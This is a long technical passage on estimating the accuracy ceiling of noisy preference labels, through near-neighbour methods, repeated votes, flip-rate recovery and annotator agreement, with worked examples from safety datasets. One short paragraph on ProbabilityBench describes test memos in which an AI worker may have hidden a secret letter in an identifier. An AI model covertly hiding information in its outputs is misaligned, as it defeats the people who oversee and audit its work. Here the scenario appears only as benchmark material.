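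Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density, and that both the density and the label probability are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the same limit for every distribution of numerical inputs and 0/1 labels. However, the proof does not establish how much data the rule needs before its error rate is close to D. The inequality between D and the Bayes error holds for any two independent labels of the same input and does not depend on neighbours, so a developer who estimates D by asking two annotators about each comparison gets the same range.

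Cover and Hart also covered labels with more than two classes, such as an annotator's choice of the best of several responses. With C classes, the bottom of the range is still 1 − D, and the top becomes

1 − D / (1 + √(1 − C·D/(C − 1))).

Renggli and colleagues base the estimates in their Snoopy system on this optimistic end but caution that the bound is not always tight. If annotators choose the best of four responses and D is 0.27, the accuracy ceiling lies between 73.0% and 85.0%. It reaches 85.0% only if every item has the same error rate and the errors are spread evenly over the other three responses. If all the errors went to a single rival response, the problem would reduce to two classes and the upper limit would fall to 83.9%. To get D from the Gamma test, one can run it on a separate 0/1 label for each class, as described earlier, and add up the C noise variances.

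### When the test label is a majority vote

*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares training on every annotator's label with training on majority votes, which it treats as a stand-in for the usual practice of using cleaned labels. As the first section showed, majority votes also change the ceiling on a test set. Suppose a developer has estimated D from single labels, but each test label is the majority of three votes. The less popular response wins if two or three of the annotators choose it, which has the probability

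3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³.

The best predictor still picks the more popular response, so its error rate is the average of 3m² − 2m³. If m is 16.1% everywhere, the error rate is 6.9%, and the ceiling rises from 83.9% to 93.1%. In the dataset of coin flips and unanimous comparisons, the ceiling stays at 73.0% after voting, because the majority of three random choices is also random.

To check that no other dataset with the same D falls outside these limits, let v = m(1 − m), whose average is D/2. As v rises, the majority error 3m² − 2m³ rises at the rate 6v/√(1 − 4v). This rate itself increases with v, so the graph of the error against v bends upwards. The average error is therefore lowest when v is the same everywhere and highest when every v is at one of its limits, 0 or 0.25. The same two datasets mark the ends as before, and the ceiling for majority labels satisfies

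1 − D ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + (1 + D)√(1 − 2D))/2.

| D for single labels | Lowest ceiling, either label | Highest ceiling, single labels | Highest ceiling, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.0% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.20 | 80.0% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 0.27 | 73.0% | 83.9% | 93.1% |
| 0.375 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.45 | 55.0% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

The range is wider for majority labels, 20 points instead of 11 at D = 0.27, because the benefit of voting depends on how the disagreement is spread across items. With a very large panel, the top of the range would reach 100%, but the bottom would still be 73.0%.

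The majority formula requires a D estimated from single labels. But many datasets include only the majority label. A Gamma test on those labels estimates how often two majorities would differ, so the ordinary formula applies directly. For example, if m is 16.1% everywhere, majorities of three disagree on 12.9% of comparisons, which gives a range of 87.1% to 93.1%. Putting 0.129 into the majority formula instead would double-count the benefit of voting and raise the top of the range to 98.6%.

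### What more votes per comparison add

Collecting more votes on each comparison can narrow the range by showing how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. The order of responses in a preference comparison is usually arbitrary, so the useful information is how the votes split.

Two votes differ with probability 2v. Three votes are either unanimous or split 2–1, and they split with probability 3v, so the third vote only makes the estimate of the average of v more precise. Four votes split 2–2 with probability 6v². Dividing the share of 2–2 splits by six gives the average of v², which is larger when the disagreement is concentrated in fewer comparisons. If D is 0.27, four votes split 2–2 on 10.9% of comparisons when every comparison has the same m, and on 20.3% in the mixture of coin flips and unanimous comparisons.

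The next table shows the range for the single-label ceiling when D is 0.27 and the share of 2–2 splits is also known.

| Comparisons that split 2–2 | Lowest ceiling | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 12% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| 15% | 77.6% | 82.1% |
| 18% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| 20.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

If 15% of comparisons split 2–2, the range of possible ceilings is 4.5 points wide instead of 10.9. The ceiling is highest when 73% of comparisons have a minority probability of 24.5% and the rest are unanimous. It is lowest when 34% have a minority probability of 50% and the rest have one of 8.3%. For the four comparisons from the first section, knowing the average of v² narrows the range from 72.5–83.5% to 75.2–80.5%.

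Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, study the same mathematics for pass@k, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. Each task has its own success probability p, just as each comparison has its own label probability. They prove that counting the successes in n attempts per task determines the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but nothing more about how p varies across tasks. Adding tasks makes the estimates of these averages more precise, but estimating the average of pⁿ⁺¹ requires more attempts per task. A million comparisons with two votes each would therefore leave the same range for the ceiling as an exact value of D.

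Singh and Singh also compute the narrowest range that the counts allow, by finding the most extreme distributions of p that would produce those counts. The two tables here apply the same idea to v. Singh and Singh point out that some counts fit only one distribution, which reduces the range to a single value. This happens in the top and bottom rows of the four-vote table.

A fifth vote adds no new average of this kind, while a sixth adds the average of v³. Further votes keep narrowing the range in this way, but in general no fixed number of them reduces it to a single value. The votes supply averages of powers of p, but the smaller of p and 1 − p has a corner at p = 1/2, so no finite combination of those powers equals it exactly.

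Labels from near neighbours could replace some of the extra votes. Group each comparison with its three nearest neighbours, and the share of groups whose four labels split 2–2 estimates six times the average of v². This works only if all four inputs have nearly the same label probability. The second and third neighbours are further away than the first, so the estimate will tend to be more biased than one from pairs.

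With repeated votes, a developer can estimate each p(x) directly from the vote shares and average the smaller share over the dataset, but this gives a biased estimate of the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows this and gives a bound on the bias that depends on the number of labels per item. The bias can be large when there are few votes. With two votes, the smaller share is one half if they differ and zero if they match, so its average is D/2. Three votes give the same average. If D is 0.27, the method would give a Bayes error of 13.5% and a ceiling of 86.5%, although no dataset with that D can have a ceiling above 83.9%. Adding comparisons does not correct this, because small panels still tend to look more unanimous than the population they come from.

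A developer who needs a single figure can assume a shape for the distribution of p. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) mentions the beta distribution as a common choice. If p follows a beta distribution symmetric around one half, D = 0.27 gives a ceiling of about 80%. Under this assumption, four votes will split 2–2 on 15.4% of comparisons, so a developer can test it by collecting four votes on a sample of comparisons. Two or three votes per comparison are not enough, since a symmetric beta distribution can match any value of D. Without such an assumption, even a perfect estimate of the noise variance only places the ceiling between 73.0% and 83.9%.

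## The case for near-neighbour estimates on embedded text

Near-neighbour methods need only one label per comparison, which is all that most preference datasets contain. Collecting more labels can be expensive. Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents for each judgement in Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ten judgements per comment on each of the dataset's seven questions cost roughly two million dollars. Embedding a large dataset and searching it for neighbours takes minutes or hours on one GPU.

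The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. The Gamma test was already far off on a cosmic-ray measurement with 32 numbers, and text embeddings have hundreds. The argument for using near-neighbour estimates anyway is that a pre-trained model does not spread texts evenly through that space, so the labels may depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions. If so, a dataset of ordinary size could contain neighbours close enough to reveal the noise.

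### Snoopy's estimate and verdict

Snoopy, the feasibility checker from 2020, was an early attempt to make this work on real text. Its embeddings came from models such as BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, so its results are now mostly history, but researchers still test its estimator. Given a labelled dataset and a target accuracy, it works as follows:

1. Split the data into a large reference set and a smaller test set.
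2. Turn every example into a vector, in more than 15 different ways, most of them pre-trained embeddings.
3. For each embedding, give every test example the label of its nearest reference example, and count how often the copied label is wrong.
4. Convert that error rate into a Bayes error, using the optimistic end of the Cover–Hart range.
5. Keep the lowest estimate from any embedding.
6. Return REALISTIC if that estimate is no higher than one minus the target accuracy, and UNREALISTIC otherwise.

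Suppose the labels are binary and the target accuracy is 85%, which allows an error of 15%. One embedding gives a copying error of 27%, which converts to a Bayes error of 16.1%, and another gives 24%, which converts to 13.9%. The second estimate is below 15%, so the verdict is REALISTIC, though the first embedding alone would have given the opposite verdict.

Unlike the Gamma test, Snoopy does not extrapolate to distance zero. It relies on finding an embedding in which the neighbours are already close enough. Renggli and colleagues justify taking the minimum by splitting each estimate into parts:

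estimate = true Bayes error + information lost by the embedding + error from the distance between neighbours − slack in the Cover–Hart conversion.

The two added parts are never negative on average. If their sum exceeds the slack for every embedding, every estimate is too high and the lowest is the best. Nobody can measure any of the three parts on a real dataset, but Renggli and colleagues found that the estimates behaved this way in their experiments as long as the label noise stayed below about 80%. If the condition fails on a two-class problem, any underestimate is limited, because the conversion can at most halve the copying error. Taking the lowest of many estimates also favours those that are low by chance, which matters when the test set is small.

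### What the convergence theorem promises

Renggli and colleagues also proved a theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers on embedded data with two classes. Let φ(x) be an embedding with d numbers, and let g be any function of the embedding that changes at a rate of at most L. With n reference examples and a vote among the k nearest, the expected error exceeds the Bayes error of the original input by

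O(1/√k) + O(L·(k/n)^(1/d)) + O(Q^(1/4)),

where Q is the average of (g(φ(x)) − p(x))².

The 1/√k term comes from the randomness of a vote among k noisy labels. With a single neighbour it never shrinks, so Snoopy needs the Cover–Hart conversion. The middle term comes from the distance to the neighbours and falls as the dataset grows. Q measures how badly a smooth function of the embedding reproduces the label probability. It is zero if the embedding keeps everything relevant to the label and arranges it smoothly.

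An embedding can preserve all the information in the text and still be poorly suited to near-neighbour estimates. Ushio and colleagues cite a 2021 result that an invertible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged, so an embedding that allowed the exact text to be recovered would lose nothing. But it could still scatter similar comparisons across the space, and then only a steep g, with a large L, would fit p(x). A good embedding for this purpose keeps L, d and Q all small.

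The theorem gives no usable number because it leaves the constants unspecified. Its rate is also discouraging if taken literally. With 25,000 examples, one neighbour and 768 dimensions, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.987, so the data barely reduce the middle term. With ten dimensions it would be 0.36. In the theorem, d is the length of the embedding vector. The hope is that embedded text has a much lower intrinsic dimension, which the theorem does not take into account, so only experiments can show whether near-neighbour estimates work on text.

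### Tests with injected noise

An experiment needs a dataset whose Bayes error is known, and no real dataset comes with one. Renggli and colleagues had built a framework called FeeBee to get round this. It replaces a random share ρ of the labels with labels drawn uniformly from all C classes. The Bayes error R then becomes

R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

With two classes, half of the replacement labels match the originals by chance, so replacing 40% of the labels adds at most 20 percentage points to the error. Renggli and colleagues used the lowest published error on each dataset as R. The table lists the text and image datasets on which they tested Snoopy, with the reference errors the formula gives.

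| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | No added noise | 20% replaced | 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 3.8% | 13.0% | 22.3% |
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 2 | 67,000 | 3.2% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 5 | 500,000 | 27.8% | 38.2% | 48.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 60,000 | 0.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 50,000 | 0.6% | 18.5% | 36.4% |
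| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 50,000 | 6.5% | 25.0% | 43.5% |

Snoopy's estimates were generally at least as close to these references as those of the alternatives, including automated model searches that took far longer. The exceptions were IMDB and SST2, where logistic regression, a simple linear classifier trained on the same embeddings, did slightly better. These two tasks are the most like preference data, since both sort text into two classes. On IMDB, the best logistic regression had a lower error than Snoopy's estimate of the lowest possible error, so the estimate was too high. A developer who has already computed the embeddings could also fit a linear model and keep whichever error is lower.

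The choice of embedding mattered a great deal, and no single embedding would have been a safe default even for two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST2. On IMDB, using USE-Large instead of XLNet doubled the gap between the estimate and the best known error. On SST2, using XLNet instead of USE-Large made the gap 1.5 times as large.

The injected noise makes these tests look harder than they are. The neighbours depend only on the inputs, so replacing labels changes the copying error predictably. After the Cover–Hart conversion, an estimate R̂ becomes R̂ + ρ(1 − 1/C − R̂), and the true Bayes error follows the same formula. Any initial gap between the estimate and the true error therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ, however poor the neighbours are. If the estimate for IMDB were 10% without added noise, it would be 26% with 40% of labels replaced, and the gap would fall from 6.2 points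 to 3.7. The runs at 20% and 40% therefore add little evidence about the estimator beyond the run on the original labels.

Noise from real annotators is a better test. Renggli and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with error rates of 9% to 40%. Snoopy again came closer than the alternatives, though the true Bayes error was known only to within a wide range, derived from theory. The study had no comparable text dataset.

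Speed was Snoopy's clearest advantage. It took about 16 minutes on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning one image model with a single choice of settings took almost ten hours. On Yelp it took 8.5 hours, mostly to run the larger language models. Correcting a label does not change which examples are neighbours, so Snoopy could update its estimate in 0.2 milliseconds with 50,000 reference and 10,000 test examples. A team could watch the estimated ceiling rise while relabelling a dataset.

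Snoopy also plots the estimate against the number of examples, so that a user can see whether it is still falling. It extrapolates the copying error with a straight line on logarithmic scales, so the extrapolated error always falls towards zero, however noisy the labels are. By this extrapolation, fewer than 10,000 extra examples would bring the estimate for CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels replaced down to a 50% error, which is plausible. For targets that the noise put out of reach, the extrapolation gave figures of 16 million and 84 million, and Renggli and colleagues advise against trusting extrapolations that long.

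### A test with known answers

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a stand-in by writing programs that generate short memos about simulated cases, such as a paper under peer review or a company that may default on its debts. The programs fix how the outcome depends on facts the memo includes and facts it leaves out, so the exact label probability of every memo is known, and so is the Bayes error. Dai and colleagues also question FeeBee's use of the best published error, which could be too low if models have overfitted the test set.

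They ran Snoopy's one-neighbour method and a five-neighbour version on 4,000 cases. The estimated ranges for the Bayes error often lay entirely above the true value, most clearly in the least noisy settings, where the true values were 3.4% for peer review and 2.6% for credit risk. More data closed the gap only slowly. Each case included eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a report. Removing these details lowered the estimates in the low-noise settings but did not correct them.

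These estimators used a table of facts about each case, with similar weight on every fact, and did not use an embedding of the memo. The result therefore shows what happens when neighbours are far apart in a space full of irrelevant variation. A good embedding is supposed to prevent that, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether one would.

They left out a third kind of memo because the table contained no signal that a neighbour search could use. In these memos, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at one position in a 16-letter identifier, and the position depends on the type of report. In one run, an AI agent read 50 labelled examples and wrote a program that made the best possible prediction on all 500 test memos. The labels were about 98% predictable, but only to a model that looked for an exact rule.

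### Recovering flip rates from three neighbours

Snoopy and the Gamma test summarise the noise in one number. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) estimates a separate error rate for each class. The method assumes that every example has a true label, which annotators sometimes flip, and that the chance of a flip depends only on the true label. It also assumes label clusterability, meaning that an example and its two nearest neighbours share a true label. The three observed labels then act like three independent attempts to label one example.

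With two classes there are three unknowns. Let π be the share of examples whose true label is 1, u the probability that such an example gets the label 1, and b the probability that an example whose true label is 0 gets the label 1 by mistake. The flip rates are 1 − u and b. Now count how often an example has the label 1 (c₁), how often it and its nearest neighbour both do (c₂), and how often all three do (c₃):

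c₁ = πu + (1 − π)b

c₂ = πu² + (1 − π)b²

c₃ = πu³ + (1 − π)b³

To solve these, let S = u + b and P = ub. Both u and b satisfy t² = St − P, which gives c₂ = S·c₁ − P and c₃ = S·c₂ − P·c₁. Therefore

S = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) and P = S·c₁ − c₂.

The two probabilities are (S ± √(S² − 4P))/2. The larger is u if annotators are more likely to give the label 1 when it is true than when it is false. Then π = (c₁ − b)/(u − b).

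Suppose the counts are c₁ = 0.62, c₂ = 0.502 and c₃ = 0.4406. Then S = 1.1 and P = 0.18, so u = 0.9, b = 0.2 and π = 0.6. Annotators flip 10% of the true 1s and 20% of the true 0s. A model that always predicted the true label would match the observed label 86% of the time, which is the accuracy ceiling.

Three labels determine a single ceiling here because clusterability and constant flip rates allow p(x) only two values, u and b. In general, no fixed number of labels is enough. The disagreement rate in this example is 23.6%, which alone would only place the ceiling between 76.4% and 86.3%. With the two assumptions added, the estimate is close to the top of that range, because they rule out near-ties, on which annotators split evenly.

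Zhu and colleagues proved that the solution is unique for any number of classes if clusterability holds, the true label is the most likely to be observed, and no class's pattern of observed labels is a mixture of the others'. They fit the flip rates numerically when there are more than two classes. They also proposed a local version that lets flip rates vary across the dataset by solving the equations separately within groups of similar examples.

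Clusterability holds more often in some embeddings than in others. On CIFAR-10, 99.99% of images shared a true class with both neighbours when the image model was trained on clean labels. The share fell to 88–89% when the model was trained on labels with 20% noise, and to 78–80% with 40% noise. The assumption is harder to interpret for preferences, because there may be no true label when two responses are almost equally good.

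### From images to text

Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, found that the three-neighbour method did worse on text. They embedded four text datasets with BERT, which gives vectors of 768 numbers, and flipped labels at known rates. They suspected that a plain similarity score gives too much weight to parts of the vector unrelated to the label, such as traces of common words. To correct this, they rotated the vectors so that the components were uncorrelated, then weighted each component by how informative it was about the observed labels. They proved that, with two classes and moderate flip rates, one measure of this informativeness ranks the components in the same order whether it is calculated from the observed labels or the unknown true ones.

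The table gives the error in the estimated flip rates before and after this change. With two classes, the error is the average across the two rates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels flipped | Error, plain similarity | Error, weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topics) | 4 | 18% | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| AG's News (topics) | 4 | 54% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| DBpedia (subjects) | 14 | 31% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
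| DBpedia (subjects) | 14 | 71% | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 2 | 11% | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 2 | 40% | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 5 | 20% | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 5 | 57% | 19.1 | 18.1 |

Weighting helped everywhere, and the results for DBpedia are good. On the toxic comments with few flipped labels, though, the remaining error of 10 points is almost as large as the flip rate. Part of this error may come from mistakes that were probably already in the original labels. The method would include those mistakes in its noise estimate, but the score compares that estimate with the flip rate alone. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 20% noise before any flipping. Flipping 10% of its labels brings the total to 26%, so a perfect estimate would seem 16 points too high, while flipping 40% would leave a gap of only 4 points.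 The errors in the table also fall as the number of flips rises.

The estimates for Yelp reviews stayed poor throughout. Whether a review deserves three stars or four is a matter of degree, and similar reviews often get different ratings. Choosing the better of two decent answers is more like rating a review than sorting articles by subject.

### Label errors in safety data

In their 2023 study of data credibility, Zhu and colleagues applied the three-neighbour method to eleven sets of labels for training harmless language models. Seven came from Civil Comments, one for each question in the dataset. The others were BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, from a group at Peking University, and Anthropic's Harmless and Red-Team datasets. They embedded every text with all-mpnet-base-v2, a small public model for comparing sentences, and measured similarity by the angle between vectors.

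To find individual errors, they used a method from *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022). It scores each example by how well its label matches those of its near neighbours, then flags the lowest-scoring examples in each class, using the estimated flip rates to decide how many. In the worked example above, 62% of all examples are labelled 1 and 54% are correctly labelled 1, so the method would flag the lowest-scoring 13% of the examples labelled 1.

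The study reports finding and fixing errors in 6.16% of labels, averaged over the eleven sets. The rate ranged from 2.22% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.11% for Harmless, with Red-Team at 12.36%. These figures are the shares of labels that the algorithm changed, and people checked very few of those changes.

The check covered 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from the toxicity question in Civil Comments. In-house annotators rejected the original label for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. The study reports this as a hit rate of 69%, since 415 of the 604 rejected labels had been flagged. But the algorithm flagged only 4.82% of the whole dataset. At these rejection rates, the annotators would reject about 20% of all the dataset's labels, and the algorithm would have flagged only about a tenth of those. The annotators were still more than twice as likely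 to reject a flagged label as an unflagged one. Some of the rejected labels would not be mistakes, since the study counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of the original annotators had found it so.

The estimated flip rates are more useful for finding a ceiling than the share of labels changed. In BeaverTails the algorithm changed 7% of labels, but the estimated flip rates were 15.4% for safe conversations and 11.1% for unsafe ones. If these estimates are right, a model that predicted every true label would score between 84.6% and 88.9% against the original labels, depending on the mix of classes. Zhu and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 on the original labels and tested them on labels of the same kind, so the models' scores can be compared with this ceiling, although the study does not make that comparison.

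| Dataset | Ceiling from flip rates, equal classes | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.8% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 88.4% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| Red-Team | 82.0% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Harmless | 50.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The better of the two models came within two points of the estimated ceiling on every dataset. This is the best evidence here that near neighbours in a text embedding can predict how well trained models will do, but it has limits. BERT scored above the estimated ceiling on BeaverTails, so that estimate was probably a little low, and a stronger model might exceed the other estimates too. In Red-Team, Zhu and colleagues cut long conversations into pieces and gave each piece the label of the whole, so neighbouring pieces may share a label only because they came from the same conversation.

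The estimates for Civil Comments look much less reliable. For toxicity, the estimated flip rates were 29.7% for harmless comments and 22.7% for toxic ones. At those rates, at least 29.7% of comments would be labelled toxic, but only about 14% are. The figures may come from a sample with rebalanced classes, or the equations may have fitted badly.

The Harmless dataset is the only one of these made of preference comparisons, and its result comes mostly from how the study encoded them. Each of its more than 42,000 items has two conversations and a label for the less harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", and did the same with the final responses alone. They attribute the noise to this split, because one conversation is labelled "harmless" even when both are harmful. The two conversations also usually differ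 only in the last response, so they are likely to be near neighbours with opposite labels.

The estimated flip rates were almost exactly 50%, so the labels carry no information about a conversation taken alone. Consistent with this, the trained models scored no better than chance. At a flip rate of 50%, u equals b and the formula for S becomes zero divided by zero, so the method cannot identify which labels are wrong. The 15.11% is therefore little evidence about Anthropic's annotators.

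### Setting up preference comparisons

In a near-neighbour test on preferences, each input should be a whole comparison containing both responses. The order of the responses matters because many preference files list the chosen one first. If the label records whether the first response won, every label in such a file is 1, so neighbours never disagree and the Gamma test returns a noise variance of zero.

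The simplest remedy is to swap the two responses in a random half of the comparisons and change their labels to match. This removes the false certainty but wastes data. Let z be the embedding of the first response minus that of the second, each computed together with the prompt. Swapping the responses turns z into −z. Two very similar comparisons are then close together only if their responses are in the same order, so random swapping loses about half of the best matches.

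Adding a mirrored copy of each comparison lets every comparison find its closest match in either order. For a comparison with difference z and label y, the copy has difference −z and label 1 − y. A comparison must not count its own copy as a neighbour, because the copy has the opposite label by construction. The copy is 2‖z‖ away, which is very close when the responses have similar embeddings, so the error would be concentrated on similar responses.

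To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the embedding is a single number, and subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's gives the following values for five comparisons.

| Comparison | Chosen minus rejected | Nearest match, own copy excluded | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | B | Agree |
| B | 2.9 | A | Agree |
| C | 2.0 | Mirrored copy of D, at 2.1 | Differ |
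| D | −2.1 | Mirrored copy of C, at −2.0 | Differ |
| E | 0.1 | C | Agree |

The disagreement rate is 0% when the chosen response is always first and 40% with mirrored copies. If a comparison could match its own copy, E would match its copy at −0.1 and the rate would rise to 60%.

Mirrored copies double the number of points but add no labels, so confidence intervals should treat a comparison and its copy as one unit. The copies also bring neighbours only slightly closer, reducing the typical squared distance by about 13% in ten dimensions and about 3% in fifty.

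Subtracting the embeddings discards most of what the two responses share, including information about the prompt. Annotators may prefer the longer answer when the prompt asks for an essay and the shorter one when it asks for a date, yet the difference vectors could look similar. Such pairs would add disagreement that could be predicted from the prompt. Appending an embedding of the prompt to the vector, and leaving that part unchanged in the mirrored copy, reduces this problem. A developer could also join the two response embeddings end to end and swap the halves to make the copy, which keeps more information but doubles the length of the vector. All these versions can be run on the same labels and compared, as Snoopy does with embeddings.

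Neighbours should also come from different prompts where possible. When an annotator ranks four responses to one prompt, the ranking may be stored as six comparisons, whose labels are not independent.

When the two responses in a comparison are listed in random order, π is one half and the two flip rates are equal. The third label then adds no information, and the three-neighbour method always gives the optimistic end of the range that D gives, which is 83.9% at D = 0.27.

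A developer can check the whole set-up using the cosmic-ray researchers' control, by keeping the real embeddings and generating artificial labels from a smooth reward function with a known amount of noise. Flipping some of the real labels would be a weaker check, because the estimate rises by the predicted amount even when the neighbours are poor.

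## The case for collecting repeated labels instead

A near-neighbour estimate treats two similar comparisons as if they were one. A developer can avoid this by asking a second annotator about the same comparison. Both labels then share the same p(x), however sharply p(x) changes between nearby inputs. Two solutions that differ by one digit cause no trouble, because the labels of one comparison never stand in for those of another. The method also uses no embedding, so the embedding length doesn't matter.

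When each comparison has two labels, the fraction of comparisons where the two labels differ estimates D. With more labels, the estimate averages disagreement over all pairs of labels on the same comparison. It is unbiased even in small samples, as long as the annotators are drawn at random from one population and work independently.

Many papers report kappa instead, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If annotators choose each of two options equally often, kappa equals 1 − 2D. The accuracy ceiling is then at most (1 + √kappa)/2, which is 82.8% for a kappa of 0.43.

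### The average minority share

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* estimates the Bayes error without using D, by averaging the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x) across items. If the probabilities are exact, an estimate from 1,000 items falls within 2.2 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time, whatever the dimension of the inputs. The calculation doesn't use the texts, so a company could share the probabilities and keep its users' prompts private.

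The probabilities have to be estimated from vote shares, which makes the estimated Bayes error too low when panels are small. Suppose p(x) is 0.17, so the Bayes error for this comparison is 17%. Three annotators split with probability 3 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 42.3%. The minority share is one third when they split and zero otherwise, so it averages 14.1%. A dataset of such comparisons would appear to have a ceiling of 85.9%, when the true ceiling is 83.0%.

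| Votes per comparison | Average minority share, p = 0.17 | Average minority share, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 14.1% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 16.1% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| True value | 17.0% | 50.0% |

Near-ties cause most of the bias. Ushio and colleagues proved that the expected value of the average minority share never exceeds the Bayes error. If an item gets m votes and each annotator picks a given label with probability p, the shortfall for that item is at most the smaller of p(1 − p)/(m·|2p − 1|) and √(π/2m). This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m when annotators lean clearly one way, but only in proportion to 1/√m when they are evenly split.

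For the animal-or-object version of CIFAR-10H, with about 50 votes per image, the newer bound limits the shortfall to 0.28 percentage points, where the earlier theory allowed 55.7. The calculation needs an upper limit on the Bayes error, which was taken from an image model's error rate of 0.05%. But that rate was for the original labels, which conflict less than these votes, so the real guarantee is weaker. For a preference dataset with a Bayes error of up to 27%, the same formula allows a shortfall of 14 points even with 50 votes per comparison. The actual shortfall would be smaller, and in the mixture of coin flips and unanimous comparisons it would be 3 points.

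A developer can partly correct the bias by working out which Bayes errors could have produced the observed minority share. With five votes, the average minority share equals the average of v + v², where v = p(1 − p), so the Bayes error is at most 1.6 times the observed share. With two or three votes, it can be up to twice the share.

The share of votes against the response most annotators would choose is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, even with one vote per comparison. That response is not known for certain, but some of the votes can be used to pick the likely favourite and the rest to estimate the share against it. The pick will sometimes be wrong, so this method overestimates the Bayes error on average. With five votes per comparison and p(x) at 0.17, picking with four votes and estimating with the fifth gives 22.1% on average. The minority share averages 16.1%, so the two averages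 bracket the true 17%.

### Calibrating other people's probabilities

Probabilities may also come from annotators' stated confidence, a language model, or votes collected under different conditions. Ushio and colleagues correct these probabilities with isotonic calibration. They sort the items by score, then fit probabilities that never decrease along that order and are as close as possible to one real label per item. They proved that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error converges to the true value if the scores rank the items in order of p(x). On CIFAR-10, calibrating against the original labels removed most of the overestimate that the mismatched votes had produced.

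This method could be applied to preference data, which already have one label per comparison, using scores from a reward model. But the ranking condition is hard to meet, and calibrated scores can still give the wrong answer. If half of the labels are 1, a score of 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, yet it implies a Bayes error of 50% even when every label is predictable. If a reward model misses something that annotators respond to, calibrating its scores gives an estimate of the Bayes error that is too high, because the estimate reflects how well the labels can be predicted from the scores, which may be much worse than how well they can be predicted from the text.

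### Two studies with the same agreement

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 comparisons between long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each comparison, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their best model scored 65.68%, so they attributed most of its remaining error to ambiguous comparisons.

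Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, had three travel experts judge each of 1,468 pairs of travel plans. Agreement was almost the same, 71.69%, but they arrived at a ceiling of 83.9%. They assume that each comparison has a right answer, that every expert finds it with the same probability r, and that mistakes fall equally on the other options. There were three options, because experts could reject both plans. Two experts agree if both are right or both make the same mistake, so

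agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/2.

Setting the agreement to 0.7169 gives r = 0.839, so a model that always gave the right answer would match a single expert's label 83.9% of the time.

The two studies make opposite extreme assumptions about how expert disagreement varies across comparisons. One treats the agreement rate as the accuracy ceiling, which is correct only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on each comparison. The other gets a higher ceiling by assuming the same error rate on every comparison. The third option accounts for only one point of the difference between the two ceilings, since the higher one would be 82.9% with two options.

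| | Research reports | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| Ceiling given in the study | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Range for single labels | 71.4–82.7% | 71.7–83.9% |

So 71.4% is the lowest ceiling consistent with the experts' agreement. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) had already made the general point with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

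Lv and colleagues also scored their model against the majority vote rather than single labels. For a majority of three, the same agreement rate allows a ceiling of up to 92.1%, so the model may have been anywhere from 6 to 26 points below its ceiling. If the disagreement were uniform, a fourth expert would match the majority label 77.5% of the time, which is above the supposed upper bound. The study also reports that 57.8% of comparisons were unanimous, but with three votes and two options this is nearly the same information as the agreement rate and cannot narrow the range. However, the researchers kept only the two best reports for each query, which probably produced many near-ties and would put the ceiling in the lower part of the range.

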